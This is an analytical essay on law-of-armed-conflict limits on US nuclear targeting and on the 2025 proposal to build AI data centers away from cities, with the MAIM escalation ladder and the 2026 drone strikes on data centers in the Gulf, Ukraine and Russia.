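Current American policy relies on two rules from the law of armed conflict that resemble the moral tests of discrimination and proportionality in just war theory. Distinction forbids targeting civilians or civilian objects, and forbids attacks that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This legal rule does not concern whether a retaliatory strike uses as many warheads as the enemy's attack. A related rule, precaution, requires commanders to take all feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians.

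Governments wrote these rules into the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it, declaring that its rules did not cover nuclear weapons, but never ratified it. American officials later accepted that the main principles bound the country anyway as customary law, meaning rules that states follow from a sense of legal obligation.

At first the law affected how officials described the plans more than it affected the plans themselves. In the early 1970s the government stopped listing "population per se" as a target in its guidance to planners, partly because State Department lawyers thought the law required it. But the same guidance called for targeting one or more industrial sites in each of the 250 largest Soviet and 125 largest Chinese urban areas. According to Dill and Sagan, this increased the number of urban targets. They also report that in the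 early 1990s a submarine commander asked whether lawyers had reviewed the nuclear plans, and that officials invited him to a meeting and told him not to ask.

That changed after 1995, when a lawyer at Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, told its senior staff that the law applied to nuclear operations. In 1997 lawyers objected to presidential guidance that treated an enemy's broad industrial base as war-supporting industry. General Robert Kehler, who led the command from 2011 to 2013, reviewed its targets afresh and had a lawyer sit beside him during exercises. He said planners looked for conventional weapons that could do the same job as nuclear ones.

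The public commitments since then are similar but not identical:

| Year | Document | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Employment strategy report | Plans apply distinction and proportionality; no intentional targeting of civilian populations or objects |
| 2018 | Nuclear Posture Review | Any nuclear operations will follow the law of armed conflict |
| 2020 | Employment strategy report | Plans follow the law and do not intentionally target civilian populations |
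| 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | No intentional targeting of civilians "in violation of" the law |
| 2024 | Employment strategy report | All plans must be consistent with the law; no reliance on a counter-value approach |

The 2020 entry follows Soofer and Costlow's *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (2022). The 2022 wording appears in *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy* (2022), which reproduces part of the review.

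The extra phrase in 2022 could matter, because some lawyers think the law allows attacks on civilians in certain circumstances. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) omits the sentence about intentional targeting. That omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, since the report is a five-page summary of classified guidance and rules out reliance on counter-value targeting. Still, the promise to spare civilians was clearer in 2013 than in 2024.

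The 2024 guidance also required planners to threaten "what adversaries value most" and to keep the ability to attack enemy nuclear forces. Dill and Sagan found that officials who still spoke of counter-value targeting now meant targeting anything an enemy values except civilians. The Department of Defense also said that the United States should try to end any war at the lowest possible level of damage and that it did not depend on launching under attack.

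Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count President Biden's guidance as the fourth revision of the strategy since the Cold War. Biden reportedly signed it in April 2024, and Donald Trump's administration inherited it in January 2025. A new strategy would require another report to Congress before the Pentagon carried it out. The Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons, Laws of Armed Conflict* (2026) reviews ten legal documents that the command released in 2019. One, from 2015, affirms that civilian infrastructure is legally protected in nuclear as well as conventional wars, and explains how it can lose that protection.

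### Estonia and San Francisco

Sagan and Weiner argue that these rules restrict American targeting more than most strategists realize. They illustrate the argument with two imaginary wars.

In one scenario, Russia invades Estonia and uses a nuclear weapon against a NATO air base. A large American attack on Russian nuclear forces would kill a huge number of civilians but leave Russia able to retaliate. Because the attack would not prevent further Russian strikes, the civilian deaths would be disproportionate. The United States could lawfully make a more limited strike to persuade Russia to stop, if officials reasonably expected it to work and no attack that did less harm would be enough.

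In the other, a North Korean missile destroys San Francisco and kills 300,000 people. An American strike might destroy most of North Korea's remaining weapons, and it could be proportionate if it saved enough American and allied lives. Planners would still have to use conventional weapons or the lowest nuclear yields that would work. Like McNamara's rules, proportionality therefore favors the stronger side, because it permits more against an enemy whose arsenal is small enough to destroy.

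The other half of McNamara's proposal, the threat to destroy the enemy's cities if it attacks American ones, is harder to justify legally. Under an old doctrine called belligerent reprisal, a state could break the law of war to make an enemy stop breaking it. The last time American officials explicitly claimed a right to attack civilians in reprisal was in 1995. Sagan and Weiner argue that customary law has since come to forbid this, and that the United States has not objected persistently enough to exempt itself. If they are right, a president could not lawfully use a reserve force against cities even after an enemy had destroyed several American ones.

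They also reject any strategy that relies on civilian deaths near military targets to frighten the enemy. A government that wants those deaths is attacking civilians, even if it aims only at military targets. Walzer had made much the same objection to Ramsey.

This has moved American policy some way from McNamara's 1962 offer to spare cities if the Soviets did. In 2016 the Pentagon's general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, said that American forces would obey the law "even when our foes do not do the same". American restraint no longer depends on the enemy's, which gives the enemy less reason to show restraint in return.

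Officials may not follow the rules in a crisis. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and offer lawful alternatives. But in a 2016 war game, senior members of the Obama administration answered a Russian nuclear strike by firing nuclear weapons at military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. According to Sagan and Weiner, nobody raised the legal issues.

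### Too strict or too loose

Charles Glaser, Steve Fetter and James Acton think the law has made American policy more dangerous. According to Dill and Sagan, they argue that the law rules out threats to cities and so pushes planners toward attacks on nuclear forces, which encourage arms races and give both sides reasons to fire first. McNamara's critics had said much the same. Kehler, who carried out the legal review, fears instead that rules suited to conventional war could weaken deterrence if applied too rigidly, because the risk of collateral damage helps deter an enemy.

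Dill and Sagan reply that authoritarian rulers probably care more about their own lives and armed forces than about their civilians, and that a threat is more credible if officers would obey the order to carry it out. Both points are plausible for some rulers. They also argue that counterforce has dominated for decades without causing a nuclear war, but this is weak evidence because it is hard to know how much of that was due to luck.

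Other lawyers think the American reading of the law is far too permissive. Charles Moxley, John Burroughs and Jonathan Granoff hold that any use of nuclear weapons is unlawful, because nobody can control the radiation or the risk of escalation. Sagan and Weiner answer that this position treats every weapon and every war alike. A low-yield airburst on a remote silo might prevent an attack on a city when a conventional strike might not. Their answer seems logically right, though it depends on an official correctly predicting the enemy's reply.

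Dill and Sagan's own criticism is more damaging, because they accept that some nuclear strikes could be lawful and still find that American officials stretch the rules. They identify several ways in which officials do this:

- They count objects that merely sustain a war as military targets, which can bring in the institutions through which a government controls its population.
- They can treat civilian deaths as unintended if those deaths are only a secondary purpose of the attack.
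- They leave "remote" harms out of the proportionality calculation, although fallout can go on killing people long after an explosion.
- They set the deaths against the value of restoring deterrence, a far weightier benefit than destroying any one bunker.

One former official said he knew nobody who would oppose destroying leadership bunkers because of the death toll, or who would accept a million deaths but object to two million. If the people planning an attack on Moscow held such views, proportionality would hardly limit it.

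### Two large rivals

China's nuclear buildup has revived the question of whether the United States has enough warheads to aim at every enemy missile. If planners assign two warheads to each silo, every hundred new silos would require 200 more warheads, or about an eighth of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, said that the country might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years. The Arms Control Association found a statement consistent with Vaddi's in the 2024 nuclear employment report, but none in the 2020 report.

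Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, proposed that Washington reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, because that might avoid the cost and risk of a new arms competition. The number of cities to target does not grow when an enemy builds more silos, a fact that had also made assured destruction attractive to McNamara. The proposal is surprising from the two writers best known for arguing that counterforce works, but they had already conceded that a determined country could make its weapons much harder to destroy.

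Payne (2023), a former defense official, rejected the idea and wanted the United States to threaten an opponent's military capabilities and "tools of power" instead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) added that relying on threats to cities would undermine deterrence and require hugely expensive conventional forces. It also denied that American counterforce targeting drives the arms race, since Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization. That chronology doesn't settle the matter, because American weapons had become accurate enough to worry other governments long before this modernization, and Lieber and Press point out that Russian and Chinese analysts watch such changes closely.

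Payne has the stronger legal argument, because deliberately targeting civilians violates the principle of distinction. But "tools of power" can include ministries and security services, many of them in capitals. Miller, who had uncovered the planners' definition of a city in the 1980s, told Dill and Sagan that deterrence means convincing a dictator that his state will no longer exist after the war. A plan to destroy a state in that sense would kill a great many city dwellers, even if it never listed a city as a target.

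Planners could also shorten the target list without aiming at civilians. Glaser, Fetter and Acton argue that the existing American arsenal can deter both Russia and China. Dill and Sagan point out that counterforce can include attacking conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. A plan that concentrated on armies, naval bases and arms factories would not need new warheads for every new silo, and it would put less pressure on the enemy to fire early. It would give up much of the chance of protecting American cities by destroying enemy weapons, though that chance is already slim against Russia. Gregory Weaver objects that lawful attacks on defense industry alone would damage an enemy's society far less than deliberate attacks on it, but anyone who wants to spare cities would see that as an advantage.

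Treaty limits no longer restrain these choices as they did. New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In 2024 the Department of Defense had promised to respect the central limits while the treaty was in force, if Russia did too, so that promise has also expired. The two governments could still observe the old limits voluntarily.

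Russia's and China's public positions offer little assurance that they would spare cities. Russia told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that the law of armed conflict would apply to nuclear weapons. Both countries ratified the 1977 protocol without reservations about such weapons, which Sagan and Weiner take as acceptance that the law covers them. Dill and Sagan nevertheless say that both governments appear unwilling to apply it to their nuclear forces. China has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials have doubted that pledge, and it leaves open whether China would target cities in retaliation. Neither government publishes its war plans, so outsiders cannot tell whether those plans include an option to spare cities.

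## The proposal to build AI data centers away from cities (2025 to 2026)

In March 2025, the phrase "city avoidance" appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on artificial intelligence by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They advised putting large AI data centers in remote places so that an attack on one would not endanger a city.

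Data centers are buildings full of networked computers, and AI developers use very large ones to train their most advanced models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten these buildings to stop rivals from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists, because governments can spy on AI projects and sabotage them fairly easily.

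### From espionage to missiles

Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps, starting with the mildest:

1. Espionage against a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), degrading its training, or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and deleting code.
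4. Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants.
5. Attacks on many data centers at once, and threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope cyberattacks will be enough and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want each side to know the escalation ladder beforehand, so that a government that discovers sabotage does not mistake it for the start of a war.

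Remote siting helps on only part of this ladder. Hackers can work from anywhere, and if they shut down a power plant, its other customers lose power wherever the data center is. At step 4, distance could save many lives. Step 5 includes data centers already in cities and threats against other assets, which may also be in cities.

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. In mutual assured destruction, governments threaten to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM they would threaten a project that has not yet harmed anyone. In 1962 the Americans denied Marshal Sokolovsky's accusation that they were preparing a preventive war, whereas under MAIM both governments would openly prepare for preventive attacks.

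MAIM also works only if data centers stay exposed to attack. McNamara wanted missiles that could survive an attack, so that neither side would have to rush to launch them. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also doubt that fortifying would work. By their estimate, building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still hack it, recruit an insider, or sabotage the construction.

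### The silo precedent

Hendrycks and colleagues devote three sentences to advice on siting. They write that the superpowers "intentionally placed missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers", but cite no source for this history. They call this the principle of city avoidance and apply it to large data centers by analogy.

In McNamara's time, sparing cities was mainly up to the attacker, who chose aim points and held weapons back, but in this passage the target's owner spares them by choosing where to build.

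The claim about silos is mostly right. Few people lived near most Minuteman silos, such as the 150 around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. But the Air Force also put Titan II missiles in silos around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock, with 18 around each city.

The claim about command facilities is mostly wrong. The Pentagon is across the river from Washington, Strategic Air Command had its headquarters outside Omaha, and the Soviet General Staff worked within a mile of the Kremlin. Some command facilities were remote, such as the American bunker inside Raven Rock Mountain in rural Pennsylvania. But many other military targets stayed in cities, including the 60 that American planners had identified in Moscow.

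It is also hard to establish from the silos' locations that they were "intentionally" placed away from cities. Empty land is cheap, and 150 silos several miles apart need a lot of it, so the Air Force had reason to build in farm country even if it gave no thought to civilians. The precedent therefore partly supports remote siting, but it does not show that two rivals deliberately moved their most important targets away from their people.

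### Whether an attack would stay limited

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi took the proposal seriously but doubted much of it. He agreed that Cold War governments had taken some such steps, but pointed out that other states and groups had done the opposite by hiding their projects, hardening them, or putting military targets inside civilian infrastructure. A government that wants to deter an attack on its data centers has a motive to keep them near people.

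thezvi was more worried about what would follow an attack. He thought missiles fired at many data centers would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps nuclear war, and he was not confident that sabotage could delay a project even by months. He also questioned whether governments would act at all. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and superintelligence is much harder to recognize than a bomb. If he is right about escalation, remote siting protects a city from a stray missile but not from the war that might follow.

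He also noted that developers, who now need large, conspicuous data centers to train models, might spread the work over many smaller sites if they accepted some loss of efficiency. Some of those sites would probably be in cities, where buildings, power and network connections already exist.

### Where the data centers are

Companies choose sites mainly for electricity, land, permits and access to customers. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the largest AI data centers often need gigawatts of power, and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. Some American counties have suspended construction of new data centers, and some states are considering doing so. To avoid waiting for the grid, developers are building power plants that each serve a single data center.

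In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build advanced AI data centers there. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and state investment funds, but they are within range of Iranian drones.

Training can happen almost anywhere, but inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests, works better close to those users because the data has less far to travel. Companies can therefore already move some training to empty places, while they have commercial reasons to keep many services near cities. Remote siting thus has fewer drawbacks for the projects MAIM is concerned with than for the services civilians use every day.

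Russia's data centers are unusually concentrated. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of the Ukrainian business of Yandex (Russia's counterpart to Google), estimated that about 80 percent of them are in Moscow and the surrounding region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026).

### Drones in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Brookings paper opens with this attack, and the date, sites and damage match AWS's statement, which appeared in Fortune (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris.

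Brookings also repeats a less certain Iranian claim that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was meant for something else. It quotes Iranian state television as saying that the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but cites no public evidence that any country's military was using the three sites.

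Kahn (2026) reported that the attack disrupted banking and payments. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can spread their work between them, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In September AWS said it could not restore the data held only at two of the damaged sites.

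RUSI suggests that Iran may have attacked to scare off investors, send a message to supporters of the American military, or disrupt ordinary life. The researchers thought Iran was very unlikely to have known whether the sites did any military work. For an enemy with these aims, a data center beside a large city might be a better target than one in the desert, because more people would notice the smoke.

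### Kyiv, Sasovo and Kaluga

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers that autumn. On 23 September a Russian strike damaged a data center in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households lost internet access. TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same strike hit a building in the city's business center and killed four people. Russia justified its attacks by claiming that Ukrainian military intelligence was using the data centers.

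Ukraine retaliated about two weeks later. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* lists five targets:

| Date in October | Place | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank |
| 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network |

Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. The Kaluga site, in an industrial park, covers about 1.4 million square feet and draws 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The Sberbank site was still under construction, and Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that an executive said the bank's services kept working. The strikes on Yandex did much more harm to the public, as shopping,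 payment and taxi services failed and some courts postponed hearings.

A Russian pro-war blogger wrote that both countries had previously treated data centers as informally off limits, and he blamed Moscow for ending that restraint. If he was right, the two countries had a small, unspoken version of McNamara's bargain, and it failed as the bargain's logic would predict, since Ukraine had little reason to spare Russian data centers once Russia stopped sparing Ukrainian ones. According to Antena 3, an unnamed senior official familiar with the Ukrainian operation told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia they could respond in kind.

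Distance from Moscow did not protect the Yandex sites and may have made them harder to defend. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said Russia had too few air defenses to cover such a big country. A government that spreads its data centers across sparsely populated areas will face the same shortage, unless it accepts, as MAIM requires, that they should stay vulnerable.

Nobody appears to have carried out any of these attacks to stop a rival from building superintelligence, so they are poor evidence of whether MAIM would deter anyone. They do show that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can cause lasting damage to a data center. Most experts expected the Russian repairs to take months or years.

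### The duty to keep targets away from civilians

The law of armed conflict puts duties on the side under attack as well as on the attacker. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that also sets out distinction and proportionality, lists duties for the defender in Article 58. "To the maximum extent feasible", governments must try to move civilians away from their own military objectives, avoid placing those objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other precautions needed to protect civilians.

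By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The protocol covers only international armed conflicts. The Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* points out that it does not apply directly to states that have not ratified it. Article 58 therefore binds China and Russia but not the United States.

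The United States has a less specific duty under customary law. Just Security summarizes it as taking all feasible precautions to protect civilians under a government's control from the effects of attacks, and notes that the US military's manual includes the rule. Commanders have considerable discretion over what is "feasible" because they may take military success into account. The duty also falls on the governments at war, whereas a company usually picks a data center's site years earlier. Unless those governments consider this duty in peacetime, they can do little once fighting starts except move people or work out of the building.

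Article 58's duty to avoid populated areas applies only to military objectives, so it does not require anyone to move a civilian data center. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage. A data center that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that now does only civilian work would not qualify merely because it once helped train a military model.

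That is a problem for MAIM, because its main targets are projects that might produce a decisive weapon in the future. The law requires more than a potential advantage, and an attacker in doubt must treat a building as civilian. Even if the data center were in a desert, a government that bombed it because of what a commercial developer's next AI model might do would have a weak legal case, and would start an armed conflict if none existed, as Iran did with the Emirates and Bahrain.

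Most large data centers serve many customers, which may include armed forces. International law treats a building as either a military objective or a civilian object, with no separate category for "dual-use" objects, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin explain in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that if part of an indivisible building is a military objective, the whole building is, and the attacker need not count the loss of civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them.

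A government that puts military work on a shared cloud can therefore turn its own citizens' servers into part of a lawful target. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued in The Intercept (2026) that this mixing could itself raise legal concerns if it made a strike more likely or more harmful to civilians. RUSI adds that an attacker cannot reliably tell what it is hitting, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work runs, and the work can move between buildings.

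Just Security describes ways to reduce the danger. South Korea set up a separate data center for its military, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes self-contained data centers for the US Defense Department, separate from civilian ones. If separation is impossible, a government can at least keep military work off machines that hold health or banking data. A government could take all of these measures without moving anything out of a city.

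### Compared with the nuclear record

The table sets remote siting beside the nuclear plans for sparing cities.

| | Sparing cities in a nuclear war | Remote AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The attacker, during the war | The owner, years earlier |
| Promise needed from the enemy | Yes, if cities serve as hostages | No |
| Harm far from the target | Fallout | Power cuts and lost services |
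| Civilian use of the target | Usually none for a missile silo | Often extensive |
| Targets that already exist | Some bases and headquarters stayed in cities | Data centers in cities stay there |
| How a rival might read a move | As preparation for war | As preparation for a bid for dominance |
| What remains under threat | Surviving cities | Other data centers and non-AI assets |

The proposal's greatest advantage is that it requires no promise. McNamara's offer depended on Soviet leaders noticing American restraint and returning it. Building a data center in a desert gives the nearest city some protection even if the enemy has no interest in restraint. The owner can also check the distance between the data center and the city on a map, long before any war.

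Nearly as important, a conventional warhead that hits a remote data center leaves no fallout to drift over a city. Because of fallout, even a nuclear attack on remote missile silos could have killed up to about 20 million Americans. Missiles that can carry either kind of warhead would bring back some of the old uncertainty, since the defender might not know which kind was coming until it landed.

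Existing data centers limit the policy's reach. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) explains that they can't be moved quickly because they need heavy power lines, cooling and fast network connections. A rule for new construction would still cover a growing share of the total, because the industry is expanding fast. Brookings reports that some analysts expect the largest cloud companies alone to spend more than a trillion dollars a year on infrastructure by 2027.

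A rival might also misread the move. The Soviet officers of 1963 had suggested that moving bases out of cities would look like preparation for war. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recommend building data centers away from cities, also warn against a government project to build superintelligence in an American desert compound, which satellites could easily see and a rival could attack first. The remote data centers would look much like that compound from above, so a rival might mistake one for the other.

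The two recommendations can be reconciled, because the paper objects to the bid for dominance itself and also calls for inspections that would let a rival see what a data center is doing. If companies have been building in the desert for years because land and power are cheap there, one more data center is weak evidence of such a bid. A sudden transfer of chips and researchers from city sites to a guarded compound would be much more alarming.

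At the top of the ladder, states would return to holding something valuable hostage. In discussing data centers buried too well to hit, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could threaten a rival's non-AI assets to stop a project before it went online. They don't specify the assets, but ports, refineries and government buildings would all qualify, and many of these are in cities. If siting or fortification makes a data center hard to attack, an enemy may turn to a target it can reach, leaving the nearest city no safer than before.

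Some people will worry that a remote data center is easier to threaten, because an attacker who expects few civilian deaths has less reason to hold back. The same worry arose over accurate nuclear weapons. The reply is that leaving the data center in a city uses its neighbors as a shield, and that under MAIM a believable threat of attack is supposed to prevent the project that would provoke one. Suppose a strike kills 20 people at a remote site and 100 at an urban one. Remote siting then saves lives unless it makes a strike more than five times as likely. But if each strike also leads to fighting that kills another 1,000 people on average, the totals become 1,020 and 1,100, and remote siting leads to more deaths if it makes a strike even 8 percent more likely. The reply is therefore convincing only if the fighting is likely to stop after the first strike.

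### The same data center in two places

A hypothetical data center would draw 300 megawatts and have 150 people working in it. It would train AI models, and it would also store patient records for a group of hospitals and process payments for several banks. The owner could build it at the edge of a city or in a desert 80 miles from the nearest town.

A 300-megawatt data center at the city's edge buys electricity from a 1,000-megawatt plant that also supplies the city. The plant's other 700 megawatts are enough for about 580,000 homes, at an average of 1.2 kilowatts each. If the data center is built in the desert instead, its owner builds a 300-megawatt plant to supply it alone.

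| What the enemy disables | Harm at the city's edge | Harm in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Danger to 150 staff and to neighbors | Danger to 150 staff |
| The power plant | Danger to plant workers, and power cuts for up to 580,000 homes | Danger to plant workers |
| The services | Hospitals lose records, banks lose payments | The same |

An attack on a data center endangers its staff whether it is at the city's edge or in the desert. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether some data center workers could lose their legal protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. At the city's edge, an attack also endangers the neighbors, through stray missiles, fire and falling debris. A desert site would have almost no neighbors unless the owner housed the workers and their families beside it because 80 miles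 is too far to commute.

The recent attacks loosely fit this part of the comparison. The strike in central Kyiv killed four people. At Vladimir, Yandex reported no injuries among its employees, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). But Vladimir is also a city, and the weapons, the buildings and the number of people inside may have differed, so comparing the two strikes gives little indication of how many lives distance alone would save.

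The harm to civilians from an attack on a data center's power plant depends more on who else uses the plant than on how far it is from a city. An attack on a plant at the city's edge, meant to stop a training run, could also cut power to homes, water pumps and hospitals, though other plants on the grid might replace some of it. An attack on a desert plant would cut power to nobody else if the plant served only the data center. But if the owner sold spare electricity to the grid, people far away might come to depend on the plant. The third and fourth steps of the MAIM ladder both include attacks on power plants, so moving a data center away from cities would leave a good part of the danger in place if its plant also supplied other people.

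An attack on a data center deprives hospitals and banks of the same services wherever the building is. The attack at Vladimir hurt no employees, but problems with more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services followed. An attacker might not have to weigh all of this harm. As Just Security describes the law, an attacker must count lost medical services if the loss endangers people's health, but need not count a bank customer's inconvenience unless it leads to something like serious hunger.

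The owner could avoid most of this harm by using the desert site only for training and keeping the hospitals' records elsewhere. This is practical because training does not need to happen near users. It would also help a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service. But the data center in the city would not be purely civilian unless the armed forces also stopped using it.

Backup copies of data help wherever a data center is built. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries and can move many services abroad. According to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*, Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. This left its services with fewer places to move. In the Gulf, most AWS customers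 resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers whose only copy was at the two worst-hit sites could not recover it.
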